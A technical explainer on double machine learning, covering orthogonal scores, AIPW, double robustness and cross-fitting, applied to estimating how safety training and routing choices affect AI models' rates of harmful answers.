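# Double machine learning for estimating the causal effects of AI training and deployment choices

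## What is being estimated, and why do many covariates make it hard?

Double machine learning (DML) is a statistical method for estimating a single causal effect when many other variables also influence the result. It comes from econometrics, where researchers ask, for example, how much a job-training programme raises wages. The people who enrol in such a programme differ from those who don't in dozens of recorded ways. Victor Chernozhukov and six co-authors set out the method in 2018. Researchers use flexible machine-learning models to make predictions from the other variables, then put those predictions into an equation, called an orthogonal score, that small prediction errors barely affect.

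Companies that build AI systems face the same kind of question, such as how much safety training reduces harmful answers. Safety training comes after pretraining and aims to make a model refuse or avoid harmful behaviour. The obvious way to measure its effect is to compare models that have had a lot of it with models that have had little or none.

Such models also differ in many other ways. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, put translated harmful requests to leading open models and counted how often each one complied unsafely. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Qwen3.5-27B to 13.7% for Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct. These models differ in safety training, but also in developer, size and pretraining data, so comparing their rates does not isolate the effect of any one of these. The researchers then fine-tuned several open models on their own safety data and compared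 each one with itself before the fine-tuning. For the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, the rate fell from 15.9% to 1.7%. Architecture and pretraining are the same before and after, so far more of this drop can be attributed to the training than in the comparison between models. But the fine-tuning mix also included general instruction data, and the model's score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 84.0 to 67.9. The drop in unsafe compliance is therefore the effect of the whole mix on a model that its developer had already tuned.

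*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) uses both kinds of comparison to study two styles of safety training. The older style teaches a model to comply or refuse according to the user's apparent intent, and the newer one rewards the most helpful answer the content policy allows. The production models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, differ in architecture, data and overall capability as well as in safety training, while the controlled pair differs only in safety training. Human reviewers rated 90% of GPT-5 Thinking's answers safe, against 85% of o3's. In the controlled pair, the figures were 90% for the newer style and 87% for the older. The two comparisons differed more on malicious prompts, where an automated grader put GPT-5 Thinking 10 percentage points ahead of o3 but rated the controlled models about level.

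Someone who had only the released models might have credited the new training with all 10 points. The training may work better on a stronger model, which is how Yuan and colleagues interpret the result, but the production figures alone cannot separate that explanation from the other differences between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking.

### Potential outcomes and the average treatment effect

Statisticians make the question precise with potential outcomes. Take a unit, meaning the thing that receives the treatment and whose outcome someone measures. Let D = 1 if it gets the treatment and D = 0 if it does not. Each unit has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the treatment and Y(0) without it. If the unit is a training run, Y(1) is the rate of harmful answers from the finished model when the run includes safety training, and Y(0) is the rate when the same run leaves it out. The average treatment effect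 is the mean difference over all units:

ATE = E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

An ATE of −0.05 would mean that safety training lowers the rate of harmful answers by five percentage points on average.

Most data show only one of the two outcomes for each unit. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (Chernozhukov, Hansen and colleagues, 2024) relates the observed outcome Y to the two potential outcomes with a consistency assumption, which states that Y equals Y(1) for treated units and Y(0) for the rest. This assumption requires the treatment to be one well-defined thing. For example, if a dataset records both of OpenAI's training styles as "safety training: yes", there is no single Y(1).

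A plain comparison of group averages then breaks down as follows:

E[Y | D=1] − E[Y | D=0] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | D=1] + { E[Y(0) | D=1] − E[Y(0) | D=0] }

The part in curly brackets is the gap that would have existed if nobody had received the treatment. It is usually nonzero because of confounding, in which a common cause influences both the treatment and the outcome. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) gives calendar time as a prominent example in AI. Newer model families reach a given benchmark score with much less computation, which makes their architectures look good, but developers have also tuned newer training data towards benchmark tasks. Safety comparisons can be confounded in the same way if newer models have both more safety training and cleaner pretraining text.

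### The assumptions behind adjustment

Random assignment makes the bracketed gap zero on average. Without it, researchers adjust for covariates (the other recorded variables, X), which works only under certain assumptions.

Unconfoundedness is the assumption that, among units with the same covariates, treatment is as good as random. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, use the example of a router, a program that sends each user's prompt to one of several language models. If the router sends harder prompts to the larger model, the larger model looks worse than it is. Unconfoundedness holds given the prompt text if the router chooses a model from that text alone and the log keeps the text. It fails if the router also uses the user's account history, the history predicts harmful requests, and the log omits it. No check on the logged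 data can show which case applies. Chernozhukov and colleagues call the assumption fundamentally untestable, and Frauen and colleagues list as an open question whether the prompt and logged context are enough in real routing data.

Overlap requires that both treated and untreated units occur at every value of the covariates X, so the probability of treatment given X (the propensity) must lie strictly between 0 and 1. If a router sends every chemistry prompt to the safety-trained model, there are no chemistry answers from the other model to compare.

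One unit's treatment must also not affect another unit's outcome, a condition called no interference. Suppose a developer trains model B on text that model A wrote. Safety training on A can then change B's rate of harmful answers, so B is no longer an unaffected comparison for A. König and colleagues point to a more severe case, in which the units are documents within a single training run. Training on one document changes the parameters that process all the others.

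An invented log of 1,000 prompts shows what adjustment does. The router in this example prefers the safety-trained model for risky prompts.

| Kind of prompt | Sent to safety-trained model | Harmful answers | Sent to other model | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 400 | 40 (10%) | 100 | 20 (20%) |
| Ordinary | 100 | 1 (1%) | 400 | 8 (2%) |
| All | 500 | 41 (8.2%) | 500 | 28 (5.6%) |

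Overall, the safety-trained model looks worse, at 8.2% against 5.6%. Within each kind of prompt it is better, by 10 points on risky prompts and by 1 point on ordinary ones. Half of the prompts are risky, so the average effect is −5.5 points, provided that nothing except the kind of prompt influenced both the routing and the harm. Written generally, with g(d, x) for the expected outcome given treatment d and covariates x (the outcome regression):

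ATE = E[ g(1, X) − g(0, X) ]

### Identification and estimation

The right-hand side of that formula contains only quantities that we could learn from a large enough log. The effect is therefore identified, meaning that under stated assumptions, the distribution of the observable data determines it uniquely. Estimation is the separate problem of getting close to that value with a finite sample.

More data helps with estimation but not with identification. Frauen and colleagues describe an evaluation that relies entirely on a judge model, a language model that scores other models' answers, and suppose that the judge favours long answers. Without any unbiased human labels, the effect of a design change on what users actually get is not identified, and scoring a million more answers would only make the biased estimate more precise.

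DML is an estimation method, and *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2026) states plainly that it is useful only after the researcher has defined the target and understood the assumptions that connect that target to the data. A researcher cannot tell from the confidence interval whether those assumptions hold.

### Nuisance functions

In the invented log, the outcome regression was four percentages in a table, which we needed only to estimate the effect. A function needed only for estimating something else is called a nuisance function. The propensity is another, since it describes how the router behaved and does not directly measure harm.

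Ahrens and colleagues illustrate the idea with a study of MTurk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Its question was how the pay on offer affects the time a job takes to fill, and its model was

Y = θD + g(X) + ε

where Y is the logarithm of the time, D the logarithm of the pay, X the features of the job, and ε the remaining variation. The target is the number θ. Here g, which depends on X alone, is the nuisance function: it captures the fact that a tedious job fills slowly at any price. If g were known, one could subtract it from Y and regress the remainder on D. The traditional shortcut is to assume that g is a weighted sum of the covariates and to fit everything at once by ordinary least squares.

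That shortcut works well with a few covariates and a lot of data. It works less well as the number of covariates p approaches the number of observations n, because least squares starts to fit noise. In an example from Chernozhukov and colleagues, the covariates have no relation to the outcome, yet a regression with half as many covariates as observations appears to explain about 50% of the variation. The usual standard errors are also unreliable when p/n is not small.

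Least squares overfits real data well before that point. In an example from the same textbook, models predict the wages of 5,150 American workers, with each model fitted on 80% of the workers and tested on the rest. Least squares with 51 covariates explains 33% of the variation in the held-out data. With 979 covariates, most of them interactions between the original ones, it explains 47% of the variation in the data used for fitting but only 15% in the held-out data. Lasso, a form of regression that penalises large coefficients, explains 32% of the held-out variation with the same 979 covariates.

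The problem is much worse when the covariates are text. *Text as Data*, by Gentzkow, Kelly and Taddy, calculates that a complete description of thirty-word messages that use only the thousand most common English words has 1,000^30 dimensions, roughly as many as there are atoms in the universe. Most of that detail is useless for adjustment, and some of it is harmful. *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) points out that irrelevant words add dimensions without removing any confounding, and that they reduce overlap by making the treated and untreated groups look more different than they are.

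Even with few covariates, harm may not rise linearly with any of them. Whether a prompt is dangerous depends on combinations of words. For example, the same chemical name can appear in a homework question and in a request for a weapon. If a linear model is a poor approximation, the coefficient on the treatment may have no causal meaning.

Machine-learning models cope with both problems, but Ahrens and colleagues warn that fitting g with a neural network and plugging the result into the formula can give a misleading estimate. Flexible learners smooth their predictions to avoid fitting noise, and the resulting errors carry over into the estimated effect. They can also overfit, so that their errors depend on the same observations that the researcher then uses to estimate the effect.

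### Prompts, training runs and the origin of the covariates

Two quite different studies can both claim to measure what safety training does.

In one, the unit is a prompt and the treatment is sending it to model A rather than model B. Frauen and colleagues set up their evaluation and routing examples this way. Units are plentiful, and a developer with access to both models doesn't need logged data, because they can send every prompt to both. Yuan and colleagues did this with about 9,000 prompts, collecting four answers to each prompt from each model. But this measures the effect of choosing one finished model over another, including every difference in how the two were made. It is the effect of safety training only if the models differ in nothing else, as in the controlled pair.

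In the other, the unit is a whole training run and the treatment is a change to its recipe. König and colleagues define the effect for a particular recipe as the expected outcome with the change minus the expected outcome without it. This matches the question about safety training much more closely, but units are scarce. The ideal experiment would train many large models with and without the change, which nobody can afford. Few existing models have fully documented recipes, and the proportions of the data sources alone can run to thousands of numbers, so covariates can outnumber units. Extra prompts do not add units, since 9,000 prompts put to two models still give evidence from only two training runs.

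The covariates also differ in where they come from, and the choice of unit affects which ones are safe to call background.

- **Fixed before treatment.** The opening prompt of a conversation exists before any model answers it. A run's parameter count and pretraining text are in this group if the developer settled them before deciding on safety training.
- **Produced by the treated model.** Examples are the length of an answer, the reasoning that precedes it and whether it is a refusal. Later user messages belong here too, since users write them in response to what the model said. Yuan and colleagues average helpfulness only over answers graded safe, so the set of answers that enters the average depends on the model under study.
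- **Computed by another model.** In the same experiments a reasoning model labelled each prompt as benign, dual-use or malicious. It read only the prompt, so the tested model could not influence the label, though the labels lean towards "malicious" in doubtful cases. Representations, the vectors of numbers that stand in for a text, are also in this group. When the labelling model reads the answer as well as the prompt, its output depends on the treated model too.

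The standard theory of DML is meant for covariates with the first of these origins, but AI evaluations routinely use covariates with all three. Whether the method works for these evaluations depends largely on which covariates a study adjusts for, because adjusting for something that the treatment changed can bias the estimate.

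## How do orthogonal scores make an estimate insensitive to errors in the nuisance functions?

A machine-learning estimate of a nuisance function always has some error. How much of that error carries over into the estimated treatment effect depends on the score, a function of the data, the effect and the nuisance functions that has mean zero at the true values. To estimate the effect, the researcher inserts the fitted nuisance functions into the score and solves for the effect that makes its sample average zero. Two scores can have the same solution when the nuisance functions are correct but differ greatly in how much an error in those functions changes the estimated effect.

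### A score that passes errors on

The partially linear model from the MTurk study is the simplest place to see this:

Y = θD + g₀(X) + ε

Here D can be any number, θ is the change in the outcome per unit of treatment, and ε averages zero at every combination of treatment and covariates. The subscript 0 marks the true function, g is the fitted function, and Δg = g − g₀ is the error in g.

Subtracting g from Y and regressing the remainder on D corresponds to the score

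(Y − g(X) − θD)D

With g = g₀ the bracket equals ε, and the mean of εD is zero. Now move a fraction λ of the way from g₀ towards the fitted g. The mean becomes

E[(ε − λΔg(X))D] = −λE[Δg(X)D]

The derivative of this expected score with respect to λ is −E[Δg(X)D]. Ahrens and colleagues point out that this is generally not zero when the covariates and the treatment are related. Solving the score for the effect gives θ − E[Δg(X)D]/E[D²], so the bias is proportional to the error in g. Any confounding that g misses stays in the outcome and becomes part of the estimated treatment effect.

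In an invented example, the units are training runs and D is the amount of safety training, measured relative to the average run. Half of the runs come from cautious developers, whose D averages +1, and half from other developers, whose D averages −1. Within each group, D has a variance of 1. Each unit of safety training lowers a harmfulness score by 0.2, so θ = −0.2. Cautious developers also clean their pretraining text, so g₀ is −0.3 for their runs and +0.3 for the others. A learner that smooths its predictions estimates these values as −0.2 and +0.2, an error of 0.1 in each group. The naive estimate of θ is then −0.25, and collecting more runs does not remove the bias.

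The bias also appears when conditions should suit the learner. Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016), in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*, simulated data in which g₀ was a very smooth function of a few variables and fitted it with a random forest, which averages many decision trees. The naive estimates were badly biased. Using an orthogonal score on the same data gave estimates centred approximately on the true value.

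### Regressing residuals on residuals

The remedy is to predict the treatment as well as the outcome. Let r₀(X) = E[D | X] be the expected treatment given the covariates, which for a yes-or-no treatment is the propensity. Let ℓ₀(X) = E[Y | X] be the expected outcome given the covariates alone. The new score is

[(Y − ℓ(X)) − θ(D − r(X))](D − r(X))

The researcher predicts Y and D from the covariates, subtracts each prediction, and regresses what is left of Y on what is left of D. When both predictions are linear and there are few covariates, this gives the same coefficient as ordinary multiple regression, a result known as the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem. The score extends this procedure to flexible predictions.

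The effect of errors in ℓ and r follows in four steps.

1. Write V = D − r₀(X) for the part of the treatment that the covariates do not predict. Averaging the model given X yields ℓ₀ = θr₀ + g₀, so Y − ℓ₀(X) = θV + ε.
2. Replace ℓ₀ with ℓ₀ + λΔℓ and r₀ with r₀ + λΔr. The square bracket becomes ε − λ(Δℓ − θΔr), and the factor after it becomes V − λΔr.
3. Multiply out and take the mean: E[εV] − λE[εΔr] − λE[(Δℓ − θΔr)V] + λ²E[Δr(Δℓ − θΔr)].
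4. The terms containing ε vanish because ε averages zero given D and X. The term containing V vanishes because V averages zero given X, while Δℓ and Δr depend on X alone. (This last step needs nuisance functions fitted on other data, which is the job of cross-fitting.)

Only the λ² term survives, and its derivative at λ = 0 is zero. This is Neyman orthogonality. In general, write η for all the nuisance functions together, η₀ for their true values and ψ for the score. The score is Neyman-orthogonal if

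∂/∂λ E[ψ(W; θ, η₀ + λ(η − η₀))] = 0 at λ = 0

for every candidate η, where W is the data on one unit. A small step away from the true functions, in any direction, leaves the mean of the score unchanged to first order.

Setting λ = 1 and solving for the effect gives the bias that remains:

θ̂ − θ = E[Δr(Δℓ − θΔr)] / E[(D − r(X))²]

The numerator contains only products of two errors. In the invented example, ℓ₀ is −0.5 for cautious developers and +0.5 for the others. Suppose the learner's estimates of ℓ₀ are again off by 0.1, at −0.4 and +0.4, and its estimates of r₀ are ±0.9 instead of ±1. The numerator is −0.01 + 0.002 = −0.008 and the denominator is 1.01, so the bias is about −0.008 and the estimate is −0.208. Errors of 0.1 therefore produce a bias of order 0.01, compared with 0.05 for the naive score.

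The denominator, which is the mean squared treatment residual, also matters. For a yes-or-no treatment, the variance of V is at most 0.25. Suppose half of all prompts are risky, and a router sends 80% of risky prompts and 20% of ordinary ones to a safety-trained model. The variance of V is then 0.16. Suppose also that this model lowers a harm score by 0.10 on every prompt, and that the learner pulls every nuisance function towards the middle as before.

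| Example | Error in each nuisance function | Bias of naive score | Bias of residual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of safety training | 0.1 | −0.050 | −0.008 |
| Amount of safety training | 0.02 | −0.010 | −0.0003 |
| Router | 0.1 | +0.060 | +0.065 |
| Router | 0.02 | +0.012 | +0.003 |

With errors of 0.1, the orthogonal score does slightly worse than the naive one for the router. When the errors shrink to 0.02, the naive bias falls to a fifth of its previous size and the orthogonal bias to about a twenty-fourth. Orthogonality therefore makes the bias shrink faster as the learner improves, but it does not guarantee a small bias when the learner is poor.

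### The AIPW score and double robustness

The partially linear model assumes that the treatment has the same effect on every unit. That is false in the invented log of 1,000 prompts, where the effect was much larger on risky prompts than on ordinary ones. For a yes-or-no treatment whose effect varies, the standard choice is the augmented inverse-propensity-weighted (AIPW) score. With g(d, x) for the outcome regression and r(x) for the propensity, it is

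g(1, X) − g(0, X) + D(Y − g(1, X))/r(X) − (1 − D)(Y − g(0, X))/(1 − r(X)) − θ

The difference g(1, X) − g(0, X) is the effect that the outcome regression predicts. The two fractions correct this prediction using the regression's errors, each divided by the probability that a unit with the same X gets the treatment this unit got. If only 20% of ordinary prompts go to the safety-trained model, the error on each of those prompts is multiplied by five.

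Neither ingredient is orthogonal alone. An error in the outcome regression shifts the predicted effect directly, and a score that only weights the outcomes by inverse propensities reacts just as directly to an error in the propensity. To check the combination, collect the weights into one function, α(D, X) = D/r(X) − (1 − D)/(1 − r(X)). With the true propensity, these weights have a useful property: for any function h,

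E[α₀(D, X)h(D, X)] = E[h(1, X) − h(0, X)]

When g₀ + λΔg and α₀ + λΔα replace g₀ and α₀ in the score, the mean predicted effect changes by λE[Δg(1, X) − Δg(0, X)]. The mean correction changes by the sum of three terms. The first, −λE[α₀Δg], cancels the change in the predicted effect, by the property above. The second, λE[Δα(Y − g₀)], is zero because Y − g₀ averages zero given D and X. The third is −λ²E[ΔαΔg], so the mean score changes by exactly this amount. Its derivative at λ = 0 is zero, so the score is orthogonal, and setting λ = 1 gives the bias of the estimate, −E[ΔαΔg].

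This product has another consequence. If either function is exactly right, the bias is zero however wrong the other one is. Statisticians call this double robustness. The invented log illustrates it, with a true average effect of −5.5 points and figures in percentage points:

| Outcome regression | Propensity | Predicted effect | Correction | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the kind of prompt | Correct | +2.6 | −8.1 | −5.5 |
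| Correct | 0.5 for every prompt | −5.5 | 0 | −5.5 |
| Ignores the kind of prompt | 0.5 for every prompt | +2.6 | 0 | +2.6 |

Double robustness is a global property, meaning that one function can be arbitrarily wrong as long as the other is exact. Orthogonality is local and concerns small errors in both functions. A smooth score that is doubly robust is also orthogonal, but an orthogonal score need not be doubly robust. For example, the residual-on-residual score is orthogonal and has no bias when r is correct, but when only ℓ is correct, it has a bias of −θE[Δr²] divided by the mean squared residual.

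Flexible learners rarely get any function exactly right, so orthogonality is usually more relevant than double robustness. Randomised experiments are an exception, because a developer who programs a router to choose at random knows the propensity. The AIPW estimate is then unbiased even if the outcome regression is badly wrong.

The weakness of the AIPW score is that it divides by the propensity. *Robust Orthogonal Machine Learning of Treatment Effects* (Huang, Leung and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a true propensity of 0.01 and an estimate of 0.05. These differ by 0.04, but their inverses, 100 and 20, differ by 80. Only 1% of such units receive the treatment, so on average 80 × 0.01 = 0.8 of the outcome regression's error at those covariates passes into the estimated effect. If the true and estimated propensities are swapped, four times the error passes through. A common remedy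 is to cap estimated propensities at, for example, 0.01 and 0.99, which Huang and colleagues regard as a trick without a theoretical basis.

### From Neyman's test to double machine learning

Jerzy Neyman introduced orthogonal scores in 1959 in the C(α) test, which tests a hypothesis about one parameter of a model when the others are unknown. The natural score is the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to the parameter of interest, but errors in estimating the other parameters affect it. Neyman subtracted a multiple of the derivative with respect to those parameters and chose the multiple so that the effect of the errors cancelled. In linear regression, this amounts to replacing the treatment with its residual from a regression on the covariates.

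Neyman's nuisance parameters were a fixed list of numbers. In 1988 the econometrician Peter Robinson replaced them with an unknown function and introduced the residual-on-residual score. In the 1990s James Robins, Andrea Rotnitzky and co-workers developed the AIPW score, partly while working on missing data, since Y(1) is missing for every untreated unit. Jinyong Hahn derived the smallest variance that any estimator of the average effect can reach in large samples, and the estimator based on the AIPW score attains it.

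Targeted maximum likelihood grew out of the same work, and Mark van der Laan and Daniel Rubin introduced its general form in 2006. It uses the same two nuisance functions as AIPW but applies the correction earlier. The researcher adjusts the fitted outcome regression until the average correction is zero, then averages the predicted effects. Because the result is a difference between predictions, it stays within known limits, such as the 100% maximum for a rate of harmful answers.

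Most of this theory required the fitted functions to come from a fairly simple class. Chernozhukov and colleagues note that the usual version of this requirement excludes even a linear model whose number of covariates grows with the sample. Their 2016 preprint, written with Robins and published in a journal in 2018, kept the orthogonal scores and replaced the requirement with data splitting. They called the method "double" because the researcher solves two prediction problems, one for the outcome and one for the treatment. In a short companion paper, *Double/Debiased/Neyman Machine Learning of Treatment Effects*, Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2017) instead use "double" to mean that the orthogonal score removes one bias and the data splitting removes another.

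### Building scores for other targets

Researchers often want to estimate something other than the ATE, such as the average effect on the treated units. Ahrens and colleagues describe a general way to make a non-orthogonal score orthogonal. They differentiate the score with respect to the nuisance function, average the derivative given the variables that the function depends on, multiply this average by the function's residual, and add the product to the score. The added term has mean zero at the true values, so the target does not change. When the nuisance function has an error, the resulting change in the added term cancels the change in the original score.

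For the naive score (Y − g(X) − θD)D, the derivative with respect to g is −D. Its average given X is −r(X), and the residual is Y − θD − g(X). Adding the product gives

(Y − θD − g(X))(D − r(X))

This score is orthogonal and also doubly robust, but g is harder to fit in practice than ℓ. A learner can fit ℓ by predicting Y from X, whereas g is the average of Y − θD given X, so the researcher usually needs a first estimate of θ before fitting g. The same method turns the inverse-propensity score into the AIPW score.

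Another method, called concentrating out, starts from a criterion such as squared prediction error. For each value of θ, the researcher finds the best nuisance function, substitutes it into the criterion, and differentiates with respect to θ. In the partially linear model with squared prediction error, the best nuisance function is E[Y − θD | X], and the method gives the residual-on-residual score.

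An orthogonal score does not always give the most precise estimate. Chernozhukov and colleagues observe that every efficient score is orthogonal, but some orthogonal scores are inefficient and may still be preferable. For example, the residual score in the partially linear model is efficient only if the variance of ε is constant. If the variance changes with D and X, the efficient score includes that variance as another nuisance function, which the researcher must estimate well.

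Deriving the correction by hand is difficult for some targets. Suppose D is the amount of safety training and the target is the average effect of increasing it slightly. The predicted effect is the slope of g(d, X) in d. The matching weight is minus the derivative, with respect to d, of the logarithm of the treatment's density given X. This derivative is even harder to estimate than the density itself, which is already hard to estimate with many covariates.

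A theorem from functional analysis offers a way round this. Let M(h) stand for the operation that defines the target, so that M(h) = h(1, X) − h(0, X) for the ATE and M(h) is the slope of h for the average effect of slightly more treatment. Under suitable conditions, the Riesz representation theorem guarantees a unique function α₀, the Riesz representer, such that E[M(h)] = E[α₀(D, X)h(D, X)] for every h. The weights in the AIPW score are the representer for the ATE. The orthogonal score has the same form for every such target:

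M(g) + α(D, X)(Y − g(D, X)) − θ

Since the representer is defined by this equation, a learner can estimate it without a formula for it. The mean squared error E[(α − α₀)²] equals E[α²] − 2E[M(α)] plus a constant, and the first two terms do not contain α₀. For the ATE, the learner chooses the function α that minimises the average of α(D, X)² − 2[α(1, X) − α(0, X)]. This approach is called automatic debiasing, and Ahrens and colleagues attribute its recent development to Chernozhukov, Newey, Singh and others. It never divides by an estimated propensity, but it does not fix poor overlap. Where treated units are rare, the true representer is large and there are few observations to learn it from.

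### Higher-order orthogonality

An ordinary orthogonal score removes the first-order effect of nuisance errors but leaves a squared one. *Orthogonal Machine Learning* (Mackey, Syrgkanis and Zadik, 2017) examines whether a score can remove the squared effect as well. It defines a score as k-th order orthogonal if all its derivatives with respect to the nuisance functions, up to order k, average zero given the covariates. The remaining bias then depends on products of k + 1 errors. With errors of 0.1, a second-order score would leave a bias of roughly 0.001, ignoring constants. A second-order score also tolerates nuisance estimates that converge more slowly than an ordinary orthogonal score allows.

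Their simulation had 5,000 observations, 1,000 covariates, of which 100 mattered, and a true effect of 3. Estimates from the ordinary orthogonal score centred on 2.78 with a spread of 0.022, so a researcher would have been confident in an estimate that was too low. Estimates from the second-order score centred on 3.00 with a spread of 0.032.

Mackey and colleagues proved that a second-order score exists in the partially linear model if and only if the treatment residual V is not normally distributed. They applied such scores to pricing, where shops offer random discounts from a short list and the residual is far from normal.

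Jin, Mackey and Syrgkanis (2025), in *It's Hard to Be Normal*, showed that the obstacle extends beyond one way of building scores. They considered methods whose only information about the nuisance functions comes from estimates with errors of a certain size. If V is normal, no such method can improve on the squared-error rate of DML by more than logarithmic factors, even given the exact variance of V. If V is independent of the covariates and not normal, their estimators do better by using further features of its distribution, such as its skewness.

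The most important case for AI evaluation is a yes-or-no treatment, such as sending a prompt to model A or model B. For such treatments, Jin and colleagues proved that DML already has the best possible worst-case rate, even when the effect is the same for every unit. Huang and colleagues propose a higher-order score for the ATE that avoids inverse propensities and was more stable than DML in their experiments. It may well help when propensities are extreme, but because of the lower bound, it cannot in general beat the squared-error rate without additional knowledge about the nuisance functions.

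### Errors in the functions and errors in the covariates

The derivations above use the nuisance functions only as conditional means given X. They don't assume unconfoundedness, which means that the treatment is as good as random given X. Chernozhukov and colleagues (2016) describe orthogonality as a joint property of the score, the true nuisance functions, the set of candidate functions and the distribution of the data. They add that without unconfoundedness, the same estimates measure association and the statistical results still hold.

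Suppose the invented log did not record whether a prompt was risky. With no other covariates, the correct outcome regression is 8.2% for the safety-trained model and 5.6% for the other, and the correct propensity is 0.5. The AIPW score is orthogonal and both nuisance functions are exactly right for the available covariates, but the estimate is still wrong, at +2.6 points. The third row of the earlier table gave the same estimate, which a better learner could have corrected by using the kind of prompt. No learner can correct it here, because the log does not contain that variable.

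The score also remains orthogonal if the researcher adjusts for something that safety training changes, such as whether the model refused, but the estimate may then be biased.

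## What does cross-fitting add, and how reliable are the estimates in practice?

The argument for the residual-on-residual score assumed that the errors Δℓ and Δr depend only on the covariates. This assumption fails if a researcher fits the nuisance functions and estimates the effect on the same data, because each fitted function then also depends on the outcomes or treatments of the units it is applied to. Cross-fitting solves this problem by estimating the nuisance functions on one part of the data, evaluating the score on another, and then rotating their roles.

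### Overfitting bias

A flexible learner partly memorises its training data. Suppose r is exactly right, but each predicted outcome in the training data lies a fraction c of the way from the true ℓ₀(X) to the recorded Y. The outcome residual is then (1 − c)(Y − ℓ₀(X)), and regressing it on the treatment residual gives (1 − c)θ. With c = 0.2, a true effect of −0.2 per unit of safety training is estimated as −0.16, because the predicted outcomes already include part of the treatment's effect.

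Chernozhukov and colleagues give an artificial example in which the memorised fraction, c = 1/N^(1/2−ε), shrinks as the number of units N grows, where ε is a small positive number. The learner's errors shrink almost as fast as those of a correct regression with a few coefficients, but the bias they cause still shrinks more slowly than the standard error, which falls as 1/√N. If the effect and both noise variances equal 1 and ε = 0.1, the bias is about 2.5 standard errors at N = 10,000 and 4 at N = 1,000,000, so the confidence interval becomes less trustworthy as the sample grows. In their simulation, cross-fitting with two halves removed the bias and left the spread of the estimates roughly unchanged.

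The AIPW score has the same weakness. *Three Routes to One Answer* (2026), a guide for applied researchers, explains that a flexible learner fits its training points too closely, which shrinks the residuals that make up the correction. If the learner reproduced every outcome exactly, the correction would be zero, leaving only the predicted effect, which is not orthogonal.

Fitting the function on separate data removes the problem because the researcher can then treat the fitted function as fixed. The average of VΔℓ(X) over the units in the score, where V is the true treatment residual, then has mean zero. Its variance is on the order of the mean squared error in ℓ divided by the number of units. With errors of 0.1 in ℓ, 10,000 units and a variance of 1 for V, the average has a standard deviation of 0.001, about a tenth of a typical standard error.

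### The algorithm

The full DML procedure for independent units has six steps.

1. Choose an orthogonal score for the target, such as the AIPW score for the average treatment effect.
2. Divide the units at random into K groups of about equal size, called folds.
3. For each fold, fit the nuisance functions on all the other folds.
4. Use those fitted functions to predict for the units in the fold that was left out. After K rounds, every unit has predictions from models that never used it.
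5. Find the value of θ that makes the average score over all n units zero.
6. Compute the standard error from the scores at that value.

With J for the average derivative of the score with respect to θ, the standard error is

SE = √( average squared score / (n J²) )

This formula ignores the estimation error in the nuisance functions, which is justified if that error is small enough. For the AIPW score, J = −1, so the standard error is the standard deviation of the scores divided by √n. For the residual-on-residual score, J is minus the mean squared treatment residual, so the estimate becomes imprecise when the covariates predict the treatment closely.

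With the correct nuisance functions, the AIPW estimate from the invented log of 1,000 prompts is −5.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.2 points and a 95% confidence interval from −9.9 to −1.1. About four fifths of the variance comes from the 100 risky prompts that the router sent to the other model, because AIPW multiplies each of their residuals by five.

Researchers usually choose 5 or 10 folds. More folds leave more data for fitting each model but require more computation, and Ahrens and colleagues suggest using more folds when the sample is very small. *Does Predictive Performance Translate to Causal Performance?* (2026) points out that cross-fitting can make small-sample estimates less stable, because each model is fitted on only part of the data. That study used 10 folds for samples of 200 and 5 folds for samples of 1,000 or more.

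The random division into folds adds some noise of its own. A simple remedy is to repeat the whole procedure S times and report the median estimate, with the standard error

SE_median = √( median over s of [ SE_s² + (θ̂_s − θ̂_median)² ] )

where θ̂_s and SE_s come from repetition s. The second term inside the brackets adds the variation between splits to the ordinary sampling error.

Ahrens and colleagues show how the choice of split affects estimates, using data on hospital admissions and American households' out-of-pocket medical spending. For one cohort, with 176 treated and 228 untreated observations, five splits gave estimated effects between $3,204 and $3,486. The median was $3,280 with a standard error of $942, so the choice of split mattered little. Another estimate used 163 treated and 65 untreated observations from a period before admission, when there should be no effect. The five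 splits gave values from −$577 to −$1,857. Differences this large can mean that the learner is unstable, that overlap is poor, or that a few extreme outcomes dominate.

Many researchers don't repeat the sample splits as a check. *Estimating Causal Effects with Double Machine Learning* (Fuhr, Berens and Papies, 2024) reviewed 36 published applications that described their implementation in enough detail, and only 8 of them repeated the splits.

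Random folds also assume independent units. If a log contains several near-copies of the same prompt, a learner can memorise one copy and recognise another in the held-out fold, so all copies should go into the same fold. Rows from the same training run need similar treatment. *crossfit* (2026), which describes a software package of that name, warns that implementations of cross-fitting are prone to data leakage and accidental reuse of training data. With text, it is easy to make this mistake by fine-tuning an embedding model on the outcomes of the full dataset before dividing the data into folds.

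### Simulations with and without cross-fitting

Ahrens and colleagues isolate what cross-fitting adds by simulating an instrumental-variable problem. An instrument is a variable that affects the outcome only by changing the treatment. The researcher predicts the treatment from the instruments and uses the predictions to estimate the treatment's effect. If the model memorises the treatment values it was trained on, its predictions contain the treatment's noise, which in this simulation is correlated with the noise in the outcome.

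Each of the 1,000 simulated datasets had 1,000 observations and 200 instruments, of which only six carried any signal. The true effect was zero, and every estimator used an orthogonal score.

| First-stage prediction | Cross-fitting | Bias | Standard deviation | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True function known | Not needed | −0.008 | 0.077 | 95.7% |
| Linear regression | No | 0.323 | 0.045 | 0% |
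| Boosted trees | No | 0.374 | 0.037 | 0% |
| Linear regression | Yes | −0.033 | 0.173 | 93.8% |
| Boosted trees | Yes | −0.020 | 0.108 | 95.9% |

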